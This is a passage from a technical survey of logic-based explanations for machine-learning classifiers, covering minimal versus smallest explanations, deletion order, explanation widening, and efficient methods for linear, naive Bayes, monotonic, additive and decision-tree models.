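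For every minimal explanation $M$, including the smallest one, there is an order of removing features that leads to it. If we try the features outside $M$ first, we can remove them all, because the remaining set always contains $M$ and so still explains the decision. We then can't remove any feature in $M$, because $M$ is minimal. But choosing this order requires already knowing $M$.

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient, but whether it is smallest depends on the sizes of all the other sufficient sets. *ExplAIner* (2026) proves a related result, that no formula in FOIL, a logical language for asking questions about classifiers, can pick out the smallest explanations for decision trees. The proof compares two decisions, each with two minimal explanations. For the first decision, both explanations have $2^k$ features. For the second, one has $2^k$ and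 the other has $2^k + 1$.

On small datasets, minimal explanations have been only modestly longer than the smallest ones. In 2018 Ignatiev and colleagues computed both for neural networks on nine datasets with 9 to 22 features. The minimal explanations were on average 2% to 32% longer, depending on the dataset. The largest relative gap was on the congressional votes, where minimal explanations averaged 4.56 votes and the smallest averaged 3.46. The researchers conclude that minimal explanations are usually only slightly larger. That is fair for these datasets, but so few features leave little room for a gap. The digits have enough features for a larger gap, but the researchers could not compute a single smallest explanation for them within an hour.

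### Choosing the order

Since the algorithm removes each feature it can, features late in the order are more likely to stay. Ignatiev and colleagues saw this on images of the digits 1 and 3. When they tried removing pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanations consisted of the bottom part of the image. These explanations are logically correct, but they don't show why the image looks like a 3. Starting with the pixels far from the centre gave explanations nearer the middle. They also tried removing dark pixels before light ones.

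No order of removing pixels produced an explanation for the 1 that followed the digit's shape. A 1 often fits inside a 3, so the explanation has to include pixels outside the 1 that rule out a 3.

### Using fewer tests

Testing features one at a time is inefficient when most of them can be removed. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints, repeatedly splits the candidates in half and can discard a whole group after one test. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) improves an earlier version of QuickXplain adapted for explanations and adds its own method based on binary search.

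A simple binary search puts the features in a row and finds the shortest initial stretch that is sufficient together with the features already kept. It keeps the last feature of that stretch, discards everything after it, and repeats on the rest of the stretch. Each round takes about $\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ features, or ten for a 784-pixel image, so finding an explanation of nine pixels takes around 90 tests instead of 784. An explanation of 500 pixels would take thousands. This is consistent with the 2024 paper's complaint about a rival binary search, which restarts from the beginning after each feature it finds. The inventors of that search had reported that it always needed more tests than there were features.

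Any such scheme still needs at least $k$ failed tests to find an explanation of $k$ features. Showing that feature $i$ cannot be removed requires a failed test on a set that contains the rest of the explanation but not $i$, and no single test can do this for two features. Explanations for the 2018 digits averaged about 500 pixels, so no order of yes-or-no tests could have avoided much more than a third of the 784 tests.

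Running tests in parallel saves time without reducing their number. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses parallel tests on the related problem of finding minimal contrastive sets when only inputs close to the instance are considered. It also frees or fixes whole groups of features at a time. On most of its benchmarks, ordinary binary search failed to find even one minimal contrastive set within four hours.

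### Widening values into ranges

A minimal explanation fixes exact values. If it says that an income of 51,320 and debts of 8,775 guarantee a rejection, it covers almost nobody except the applicant who asked. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, therefore replace each value $v_i$ in a minimal explanation $S$ by a set of values $E_i$ that includes it, such that

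$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i \in E_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c,$$

and no $E_i$ can take in further values without breaking the guarantee. Their method resembles the deletion algorithm. For a feature such as colour, it adds one value at a time and keeps each addition that preserves the guarantee. For a number, it raises the upper limit in small steps until the guarantee fails, and then lowers the lower limit in the same way. (A yes-or-no feature can't widen, because allowing its other value would free it completely.)

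One of their examples is a classifier that grades students. All marks run from 0 to 10, and the final score is either $0.3 \times \text{quiz} + 0.6 \times \text{exam} + 0.1 \times \text{homework}$ or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project has a score of 8. The minimal explanation of the B is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". The exam has the largest weight but is left out because its mark of 10 can only go down, and the project mark keeps the score from falling below 8. Widening the explanation in steps of 0.2 extends it to quiz marks from 0 to 6.6 and project marks from 7 to 8.8.

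Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests, each made up of 100 decision trees that vote. The method widened explanations on 35 of 38 datasets, and computing and widening an explanation took 7 seconds on average.

Small steps make the search slow and large ones stop it too early. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, avoid steps altogether. Their method Onestep has a solver find the nearest value at which the class can change, and sets the limit just short of it. But the order matters here too, because the first range to widen can use up the room that the others need. A second method, Twostep, first lets each range grow by only a fraction of the available room, such as a quarter, and then makes another pass to widen them all as far as possible. The difference shows in their explanations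 of why a linear model classified a flower as the species *setosa*:

| Feature and its value (cm) | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal width, 3.4 | 2.51 to 4.40 | 2.84 to 4.40 |
| Petal length, 1.4 | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Petal width, 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| Flowers covered, of 150 | 8 | 13 |

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the methods on 12 datasets, with a linear model and a small neural network for each. On a dataset of 1,372 banknotes, Twostep raised the average coverage of a linear model's explanations from 36 banknotes to 51. The paper's headline gain of 72.6% is for a neural network on a dataset of glass samples, where average coverage rose from 1.46 samples to 2.52. Widening helped when there were few features, but it did very little for the neural networks on the five datasets with 13 or more, where explanations covered at most 1.07 instances on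 average, including the one being explained. They acknowledge that both methods start from one minimal explanation and may miss a shorter one that covers more.

### One explanation out of very many

In the unanimous vote of 101 from the previous section, any 51 voters form a minimal explanation, so there are about $2 \times 10^{29}$ minimal explanations. If the deletion algorithm goes through the voters in alphabetical order, it returns the last 51 on the list. This explanation is correct, but it names those particular voters only because of the alphabetical order.

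Whoever chooses the order in which features are tried can also use it to hide a feature. If a bank does not want to mention postcodes, it can try the postcode first, and the algorithm will remove it unless every explanation includes it. The applicant then gets a correct explanation without the postcode, even if other minimal explanations include it. A single minimal explanation is therefore not evidence that the features it omits played no part in the decision.

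Ignatiev and colleagues, who wrote of "myriads" of possible explanations for one image, suggested letting the user ask for several. Marques-Silva reports that for most kinds of classifier this relies on MARCO, an algorithm that tracks which sets of features it has not yet ruled out. MARCO picks one of these sets and tests whether it is sufficient. If it is, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal explanation and rules out every set containing that explanation. If not, MARCO enlarges the set until adding any other feature would make it sufficient, then rules out all subsets of the enlarged set. The features outside the enlarged set form a minimal contrastive set. This works well for a handful of explanations, but listing $10^{29}$ of them is infeasible.

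Some of the excess explanations come from treating features as independent when they are not. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can cause an "explosion" of redundant or superfluous explanations, and they discard these by comparing the instances each explanation covers. This method does not help with the vote, because the voters are independent.

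Ignatiev and colleagues also proposed letting users state preferences, and the deletion algorithm can follow a ranking of features without extra computation. If it tries to remove the least wanted feature first, that feature stays in the result only if every explanation needs it. This is useful if the applicant chooses the ranking, for instance to favour features they can change, but the bank can use the same mechanism to hide the postcode.

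Another reply is to report features instead of explanations. A feature is necessary if it occurs in every minimal explanation, and relevant if it occurs in at least one. Checking whether a feature is necessary takes only one test, because it is necessary exactly when the other features together are not sufficient. Relevance is harder to decide in general, though Marques-Silva cites algorithms that are efficient in practice. For the postcode, relevance is the right property to check, since it does not depend on the order in which features are removed. In the unanimous vote, however, no voter is necessary and all 101 are relevant, so the user learns little from either list.

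Counting how often each feature occurs gives a finer answer, but the result depends on whether one counts occurrences in minimal explanations or in minimal contrastive sets. For $x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge x_n)$ with every feature at 1, the minimal explanations are {1} and {2, ..., $n$}. Each feature occurs in exactly one of them, so feature 1 looks no more important than the others. The minimal contrastive sets are {1,2}, {1,3}, ..., {1,$n$}, so feature 1 occurs in all of them and every other feature in only one. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* computes importance scores from contrastive sets, again only for nearby inputs. Enumerating the sets took about four minutes on average for a traffic sign and two hours for a handwritten digit.

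## Linear, naive Bayes and monotonic classifiers

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and returns "yes" if the sum reaches a threshold. The deletion algorithm quickly finds a minimal explanation of such a decision, but sorting the features finds a smallest one. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed this for linear models and for naive Bayes classifiers, a family of simple probabilistic models, in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. Shih and colleagues' earlier exact method for naive Bayes, which uses decision diagrams, can take exponential time and memory.

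### The margin of a linear model

Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with five yes-or-no features, the weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and a threshold of 5. The instance (1,0,0,1,1) has the score

$$5\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 - 3\cdot 0 + 2\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 1 = 6,$$

so the class is "yes", with a margin of 1 above the threshold.

An explanation leaves some features free, and the class must stay the same even if those features take their worst values. The relevant quantity for each feature is therefore its drop, the most the score can fall when that feature is free.

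| Feature | Weight | Value | Worst value | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Features 2 and 5 already have their worst values, so freeing them can only raise the score. Freeing any of the others could lower it by more than the margin of 1. The smallest explanation is therefore {1,3,4}, which is also the only minimal one.

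In general, each feature contributes to the score separately, so all the free features can take their worst values at once and their drops add up. Writing $d_i$ for the drop of feature $i$ and $\Gamma$ for the margin,

$$S \text{ is sufficient} \iff \sum_{i \notin S} d_i \le \Gamma.$$

For a "no", the same calculation adds up how far each free feature can raise the score, and the total has to stay below the distance to the threshold.

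The rule also explains why the smallest explanation for the earlier linear model with 1,000 features had 251. Freeing the heaviest feature can reduce the margin by 1,000, while freeing any other feature can reduce it by only 1. Since the margin is 749, 749 of the lighter features can be freed, which leaves 251 in the explanation.

### Why sorting is enough

When the five-feature model has a margin of 1, we have no choice about which features to free. Lowering its threshold to 1 raises the margin to 5 and gives us two options. We can free feature 1, whose drop of 5 uses up the whole margin, and keep {3,4}, or we can free features 3 and 4, whose drops also add up to 5, and keep {1}. Both results are minimal. The deletion algorithm returns {3,4} if it tries feature 1 first, whereas freeing the features in order of increasing drop gives {1}.

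That order always gives a smallest explanation. Among all sets of $k$ features, the one with the largest drops leaves the least total drop free, so if any set of $k$ features is sufficient, this one is. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove the result by exchange. If a smallest explanation lacks the feature with the largest drop, swapping one of its members for that feature keeps its size the same and does not increase the total drop left free, so the new set is still sufficient. Repeating this for the second-largest drop, and so on, gives the set that sorting finds.

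The task resembles the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem of packing items with different values and weights under a weight limit. It is easier here because every feature adds exactly one to the length of the explanation. If a bank instead gave each feature its own penalty, for example because it would rather mention income than health, finding the explanation with the smallest total penalty would be a knapsack problem, and sorting by drop could fail.

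Sorting $n$ features takes "log-linear" time, meaning on the order of $n \log n$ steps, or around 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 features. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020, at the same conference, the same result for linear models with yes-or-no features, though Subercaseaux and colleagues credit Marques-Silva's group with an earlier sketch of the argument.

The method also handles features with more than two values. For a category such as job type, the drop is the contribution of the current value minus the lowest contribution of any value. For a number, the drop is the size of the weight times the distance from the current value to the worse end of the feature's range. The range has to be finite. If income could be arbitrarily low, its drop would be infinite and every explanation would have to include it. An explanation that includes a number does not need to fix its exact value. If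 higher income helps, the explanation of an approval can give the condition "income of at least 51,320", since only a lower income could lower the score.

### Naive Bayes as a sum of scores

A naive Bayes classifier starts with how common each class is and multiplies this by the probability of each feature value within the class. It is "naive" because it treats the features as independent once the class is known. The class with the larger product wins. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so with two classes the rule is to choose the first if

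$$\log\frac{\Pr(c_1)}{\Pr(c_2)} + \sum_i \log\frac{\Pr(x_i \mid c_1)}{\Pr(x_i \mid c_2)} > 0.$$

This is a score with one separate term per feature, so drops and margins work as before.

The 2020 paper illustrates this with a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or old based on which of four stations they like. The example listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4. The last three columns follow from the paper's probabilities.

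| Fact | Probability if young | Probability if old | Contribution | Contribution of the opposite answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any listener | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.20 | | |
| Likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.42 |
| Doesn't like station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | −2.94 | 5.89 |
| Likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −2.83 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Doesn't like station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.16 | −1.32 | 2.48 |

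The contributions add up to 2.53, so the classifier answers "young". The explanation can leave out station 3 because the listener likes it, which already counts against that answer. It can also leave out station 4 because liking that station would lower the total by 2.48, just less than 2.53. The explanation is therefore that the listener likes station 1 and doesn't like station 2. Even in the worst case, where the listener likes both other stations, "young" still scores higher, at 0.000361 against 0.000344.

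### Listing all the explanations

The same paper gives an algorithm that lists every minimal explanation of a linear classifier's decision. The list can be exponentially long, so the useful guarantee is **polynomial delay**, meaning the algorithm takes time at most polynomial in the input size to find the first explanation, to find each next one, and to stop after the last.

The algorithm goes through the features from the largest drop to the smallest and tries both keeping and freeing each one. The kept features must have a total drop of at least $\sum_i d_i - \Gamma$ to be sufficient.

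1. When the kept features reach this total, report them and go back to try another choice.
2. If even keeping all the remaining features would not reach it, abandon the branch.

In the five-feature model with threshold 1, the drops add up to 10 and the margin is 5, so the drops of the kept features must total at least 5. Feature 1 reaches this total alone, which gives {1}. If the algorithm frees feature 1, it has to keep both 3 and 4, which gives {3,4}. Freeing either one too would leave a total below 5, so the algorithm abandons those branches.

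Every set the algorithm reports is minimal. The last feature it kept has the smallest drop in the set, and the set was insufficient without that feature, so removing any other feature would also make it insufficient. The second rule guarantees that every branch the algorithm enters contains at least one explanation. The algorithm therefore never searches a large dead end, and after the initial sorting, the delay between explanations is proportional to the number of features.

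To test their program, XPXLC, Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets and had it list up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 decisions. Even with that cap, it found an average of about 29,200 explanations per decision. XPXLC took 0.23 seconds per decision on average and never more than 12 seconds.

They also tried STEP, the compiler that implements the decision-diagram approach. With two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory per classifier, STEP compiled only 9 of the 37. It ran out of memory on 19 and out of time on the other 9. The successful compilations took between 1 and 4,300 seconds. Even excluding compilation, listing explanations from the finished diagrams was 4 to 20 times slower than using XPXLC. The comparison is somewhat unfair to STEP, which accepts only yes-or-no features. The researchers had to split each category into several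 such features and retrain the classifiers, which they acknowledge is not ideal because it conflicts with the independence assumption of naive Bayes. But this alone seems unlikely to explain the 28 failures.

XPXLC took at most a few tens of microseconds per explanation, while Anchors averaged 1.55 seconds and SHAP almost 100 seconds. Anchors and SHAP work for any classifier, so the difference mainly shows how much time can be saved by knowing that the model is linear.

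A list of 29,200 explanations is too long to read, so a more helpful program might offer two that differ as much as possible. Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, proved that finding such a pair is NP-hard even for linear models with yes-or-no features. Their proof encodes the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They point out that this division problem is one of the easiest NP-hard problems to solve in practice, so a fast program for typical cases may well exist.

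### Finding the worst case for other scores

The argument about worst values also works for nonlinear scores. If a classifier returns "yes" when a score is above a threshold, fixing a set of features guarantees "yes" exactly when the lowest score that the free features can produce is still above the threshold. The deletion algorithm is therefore fast whenever minimising the score is fast.

Cooper and Marques-Silva proved a converse for any family of classifiers in which fixing some of a classifier's features gives another classifier in the family, as it does for linear models. If an algorithm can find minimal explanations of "yes" decisions in polynomial time, then it can also determine in polynomial time whether a classifier in the family always returns "yes", since the empty set is sufficient exactly when this happens, and is then the only minimal explanation. So if minimal explanations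 can be found in polynomial time, sufficiency can also be tested in polynomial time.

Explaining a "no" requires computing the highest score instead of the lowest, which can be much harder. Submodular scores are one example. They have diminishing returns, so raising one feature adds less when the others are already high. A bank that assesses couples might use such a score if a second salary counts for less when the first is large. For features with finitely many ordered values, polynomial-time algorithms can minimise any submodular score, but maximising one is NP-hard. The bank could then have a fast way to explain its approvals but not its rejections, which people are more likely to ask about.

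### Monotonic classifiers

In some applications, a higher value should never count against anyone. A better exam mark should not lower a student's grade, for example. A classifier is **monotonic** if its classes are in order and raising any feature, with the others unchanged, never lowers the class. (For a feature such as debt, where more is worse, we can reverse the scale.)

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, found a sufficiency test for monotonic classifiers that uses two classifier calls. The first call sets all the free features to their lowest possible values, and the second sets them all to their highest. Every other input that agrees with the instance on the fixed features lies between these two inputs, so its class lies between their classes. If both calls return the same class, the fixed features guarantee the decision.

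Their algorithm combines this test with the deletion algorithm. Consider the grading classifier from the previous section. The final score is the higher of the project mark and the weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A student with 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and no project scores 9.5 and gets an A. The inputs below list the marks in the order quiz, exam, homework, project.

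| Feature to free | Lowest input | Grade | Highest input | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0,10,5,0) | C | (10,10,5,0) | A | keep |
| Exam | (10,0,5,0) | E | (10,10,5,0) | A | keep |
| Homework | (10,10,0,0) | A | (10,10,10,0) | A | free |
| Project | (10,10,0,0) | A | (10,10,10,10) | A | free |

The explanation for the A is a 10 on the quiz and a 10 on the exam. To find a minimal contrastive set, the algorithm runs in the opposite direction, starting with every feature free and fixing them one at a time, as long as the two calls still return different classes.

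Like LIME and Anchors, the method works on a black box, but it gives an exact guarantee if we know the range of each feature and the classifier is monotonic. If the classifier isn't monotonic, we can't be certain how it classifies inputs between the two extremes. A single non-monotonic feature is still manageable, since if it has ten values, running both calls for each value takes at most 20 calls per test. Each further non-monotonic feature multiplies this number, and the researchers conjecture that full monotonicity is necessary for fast explanations.

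They compared their program, MonoXP, with Anchors on two small datasets, one about bankruptcy risk and one about diabetes.

| Dataset and method | Calls to the classifier | Time per explanation | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, Anchors | 1,217 | 0.11 s | 2.18 |
| Bankruptcy, MonoXP | 24 | 0.009 s | 2.00 |
| Diabetes, Anchors | 2,967 | 11.2 s | 1.26 |
| Diabetes, MonoXP | 16 | 1.8 s | 1.27 |

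For 64.1% of the bankruptcy decisions and 18.8% of the diabetes decisions, some input satisfies the explanation from Anchors but gets a different class. Anchors aims only for a high probability that such inputs get the same class, so these are not errors by its own standard. The exact explanations guarantee the same class, and on average they were at most a hundredth of a feature longer than those from Anchors.

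MonoXP can't be faster than the classifier it explains. In one test, the classifier was a neural network that a separate tool forced to be monotonic, and the data described the fuel consumption of cars. Listing all the explanations of one decision took 106 seconds on average, and 99.99% of that time went to running the classifier.

Monotonicity makes it easy to test sufficiency, but not to find the smallest explanation. The classifier $x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge x_n)$ is monotonic, yet we have seen that the deletion algorithm can return $n-1$ features for it when one is enough. Sorting the features by their drops does not help in general, because each feature in a monotonic classifier need not have its own separate drop.

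Listing explanations is also harder than for linear models. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a monotonic classifier with $N$ features has more than $N/2$ minimal explanations for a given decision. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any assignment makes a logical formula with $k$ variables true. The classifier gets two features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". It returns "yes" if both features of some pair are 1, or if the formula holds when we read each feature as the corresponding statement. When all $2k$ features are 1, each of the $k$ pairs is a minimal explanation. Any other minimal explanation contains at most one feature from each pair, so it describes a consistent assignment that makes the formula true. An algorithm with polynomial delay could therefore answer the question in polynomial time by running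 until it had listed $k+1$ explanations or stopped. MonoXP instead calls a logic solver once for each minimal explanation or minimal contrastive set and once more at the end.

### Additive models: straight lines replaced by curves

In a linear model, the contribution of a numerical feature is a straight line. A generalized additive model replaces each line with a curve,

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_n(x_n),$$

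and returns "yes" if the total is at least 0. The curves can be splines, which are smooth curves joined from pieces of polynomials, or the outputs of small neural networks or sets of decision trees. People often choose these models because they can plot each curve and see what a feature does.

The contributions are still separate, so the rule about drops and margins still holds and sorting still gives a smallest explanation. But the drops can be harder to compute, because a curve can be lowest anywhere in its range, not just at one end like a straight line. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows when this matters. If each feature has a short list of possible values, we can try them all, so finding a smallest explanation takes polynomial time whatever the curves are. If a feature can take any value in a range, splines remain easy because calculus gives their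 lowest points. With neural networks or sets of trees, however, even the sufficiency test is co-NP-complete. The curve computed by a network with a single input can bend so often that its lowest point is hard to find.

Even then, finding the smallest explanation is probably easier than for an ordinary neural network, because the only hard part is minimising functions of one variable. *Additive Models Explained* suggests avoiding this difficulty by grouping each feature's values into a limited number of bins, as many programs for training additive models already do.

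Finding a set of features that explains a decision can be much easier than computing scores that divide the credit among all the features. The same paper shows that exact SHAP scores for the class decision of an additive model are hard to compute even when every feature has only a few values.

For additive models made of neural networks, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, bound the drops instead of computing them exactly. They use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, to enclose each drop in an interval. The method narrows the intervals only until they no longer overlap, since that is all it needs to sort the drops. It then uses one binary search to find how many of the top features are enough. The table compares the method with two versions of the deletion algorithm, one that takes the features in a fixed order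 and one that starts with those the output is least sensitive to. The guarantee covers only inputs close to the instance.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.00 features, 36 s | 16.58 features, 635 s | 16.27 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.76 features, 133 s | 12.42 features, 474 s | 3.82 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.59 features, 318 s | 15.60 features, 146 s | 9.45 features, 250 s |

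On two of the three datasets, a minimal explanation from a poor order was three to four times as long as the smallest one. The gap in the 2018 experiments was much smaller, at 2% to 32%. The new method was slower than both alternatives on the loan data, despite the paper's general claim that it saves time.

The researchers also tried replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each curve, which is roughly what a person does when reading a plot. This took only five to seven seconds, but just 31% of the explanations for the credit data and 25% of those for the loan data were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow dips in the curves.

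### When features interact

Additive models ignore interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. One remedy is to add terms that depend on two or more features together, but then taking the worst value of each term separately, as we would in an additive model, can make a sufficient set of features look insufficient. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three yes-or-no features and two terms, one for features 1 and 2 and the other for features 2 and 3. At the instance (1,0,1) the terms are −2 and 3, so the total is 1 and the class is "yes". Changing feature 2 makes them 3 and −2, so the total is still 1, and features 1 and 3 are therefore sufficient. But the separate worst values add up to −2 − 2 = −4, which would change the class. They need opposite values of feature 2, so they can't occur together.

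Refaeli and colleagues proved that this makes the method fail in general. Even if no term involves more than some fixed number of features, finding the smallest explanation is as hard as it is for arbitrary neural networks.

They offer two ways around this. The first is to use the pessimistic calculation anyway and look for the smallest set that passes it. Any set that passes is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. This method gave shorter explanations than both versions of the deletion algorithm on only four of nine datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, its explanations contained 51% of the features, compared with 40% for the better deletion order.

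The second way is to allow interactions only within small, separate groups of features. Each group then behaves like a single term of an additive model, and the method finds a true smallest explanation. These explanations were the shortest on all nine datasets, with margins ranging from 15.7% of the features against 15.8% on Californian house prices to 31% against 55% on German credit data. Some of the larger gaps may be overstated, because the deletion algorithm averaged close to an hour per decision on several datasets, which suggests that a time limit stopped many runs before they had removed every feature they could.

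## Decision trees, decision diagrams and Boolean circuits

The path an input takes through a decision tree is easy to follow, and it is a sufficient set because the answers along it guarantee the class. However, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows that the path often includes features the decision doesn't need. The paper disputes the statistician Leo Breiman's remark that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+".

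### Redundant features on a path

Their example is a tree for the function $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$ that tests the features in order and stops once the class is certain. The input (1,0,1,1) goes through all four tests before it reaches "yes", because the first two do not settle the class. But {3,4} is sufficient, because $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 1$ make the function true whatever the first two features are.

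Removing any node would change the function the tree computes, so the redundancy is not due to poor construction. For some functions, every tree has a path that tests features the explanation does not need. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) for the classifier that returns "yes" if at least one of $m$ features is 1. Whichever feature the tree tests first, the answer is "yes" if that feature is 1, and otherwise the same problem remains with one fewer feature. Some path therefore goes through $m-1$ zeros before it reaches a 1, although that last feature is a sufficient set by itself.

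Only one input in $2^m$ takes that path, and a random input needs fewer than two tests on average. The proof therefore doesn't show how much redundancy there is in the trees people train in practice. To measure it, Izza and colleagues used two programs to train trees on 80 public datasets. One, from the company Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited its trees to a depth of six. The other, ITI, often produced much deeper trees.

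| Average over datasets | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one redundant feature | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Time to remove the redundancy from a whole tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

Redundancy varied widely between trees. Seven of the eight paths in ITI's tree for the spect dataset were redundant. These seven covered 98% of the possible inputs, and on average 65% of what they tested was unnecessary. In Interpretable AI's tree for recognising letters, only 1% of the paths were redundant. Allowing this program to build deeper trees increased the redundancy in most cases.

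The 2022 paper adds some very deep trees, including one with a path of length 40 that reduces to five or six features. It states that some examples have more than seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones. That overstates the number of redundant features, because these lengths count tests, and a path can test the same feature several times. One listed path has length 16 in a dataset with only 12 features.

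Trees published by other researchers were no less redundant. Izza and colleagues list 24 examples from textbooks and articles, and in each of them between 11% and 80% of the paths are redundant. They also found redundancy in 55% to 75% of the paths in four trees from OSDT and GOSDT, programs that search for the best possible small tree. One of these four trees classifies tic-tac-toe positions. It has a path that tests five squares, although an X in both right-hand corners is enough to guarantee the class.

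A tree has no redundancy only if every path is a minimal explanation, which the researchers consider extremely unlikely in practice. Even then, the explanations can be long. For example, every explanation from a parity tree includes all the features because none is redundant.

### Testing whether a set is sufficient

The deletion algorithm can remove the redundant features quickly, because trees have a fast sufficiency test:

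A set of features is sufficient exactly when every path to a leaf of another class conflicts with the fixed value of at least one feature in the set.

If some path to a leaf of another class doesn't conflict with the fixed values, we can change the class by setting the free features to the values that path requires. If every such path conflicts with a fixed value, no input with the fixed values can reach another class.

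The tree for $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$ has four leaves labelled "no". For the input (1,0,1,1), the conflicts are as follows.

| Path to a "no" leaf | Features that conflict with (1,0,1,1) |
|---|---|
| $x_1=0,\ x_3=0$ | 1, 3 |
| $x_1=0,\ x_3=1,\ x_4=0$ | 1, 4 |
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=0,\ x_3=0$ | 3 |
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=0,\ x_3=1,\ x_4=0$ | 4 |

The set {3,4} includes a feature from every row, so it is sufficient. The set {1,3} misses the last row, so it is not.

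A program can check whether a set of fixed features is sufficient without writing out this table. It starts at the root, takes only the instance's own branch at each fixed feature, and takes every branch at each free feature. The set is sufficient if this search never reaches a leaf of another class. Each search visits each node at most once, and finding a minimal explanation takes one search per feature, so the total time is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

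Izza and colleagues usually start the deletion algorithm from the features on the path instead of from all features. The resulting explanation applies to every input that reaches the same leaf, and it can use the ranges in the tree. For example, if the path requires an age of at most 25, the explanation can give that condition instead of the applicant's exact age, without the extra computation that widening usually takes.

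The drawback is that a shorter explanation may use features that the path doesn't test. For example, a tree for $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ that also tests the features in order returns "yes" at (1,1,1) after testing $x_1$ and $x_2$. Neither test is redundant, but $x_3 = 1$ alone guarantees the class. The measurements of redundancy above do not count such cases.

### Reading contrastive sets off the leaves

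The right-hand column of the table is also a list of contrastive sets. Each row gives the features that must change for the input to reach that row's leaf. The column contains every minimal contrastive set, because changing the features in such a set takes the input to some leaf of another class, and only the changed features can conflict with the path to that leaf.

We can therefore find all the minimal contrastive sets for a tree's decision by computing one set for each leaf of another class and discarding any set that contains a smaller one. Here we discard {1,3} and {1,4}, which leaves {3} and {4}. A decision never has more minimal contrastive sets than the tree has leaves, whereas the number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially.

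This lets us quickly answer the earlier question about a bank that hides the role of postcodes. By duality, a feature occurs in some minimal explanation exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive set. If the bank uses a decision tree, an auditor can check whether the postcode is relevant to a decision by going through the leaves once, whichever explanation the bank gave.

A single path in a decision tree can have many minimal explanations. Izza and colleagues found 39, with two to four features each, for a path of length ten in a tree for the coil2000 dataset. Listing them takes one call to a logic solver per explanation, and finding one with the fewest features is NP-hard even for trees.

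### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram works like a tree, except that branches can rejoin and share the nodes below, which can make it much smaller. A tree for the parity of 101 features needs $2^{101}$ leaves, while a diagram needs only 201 test nodes, because at each step all paths with the same parity so far can share a node.

The search from the root still works on a diagram. It visits each node at most once, so it is fast even when there are far too many paths to list. The only condition is that no path requires two incompatible values of the same feature. Otherwise, the search could reach a leaf that no input reaches. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a single approach computes explanations in polynomial time for trees, decision diagrams and decision graphs.

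Listing all the minimal contrastive sets is practical for decision trees but not always for decision diagrams, because a decision made by a small diagram can have too many of them. A diagram for the majority of 101 votes needs only 2,601 test nodes, one for each combination of up to 50 votes in favour and up to 50 against. But a unanimous vote has about $2 \times 10^{29}$ minimal contrastive sets, one for each group of 51 voters who could reverse the result by changing sides.

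### Boolean circuits and three operations

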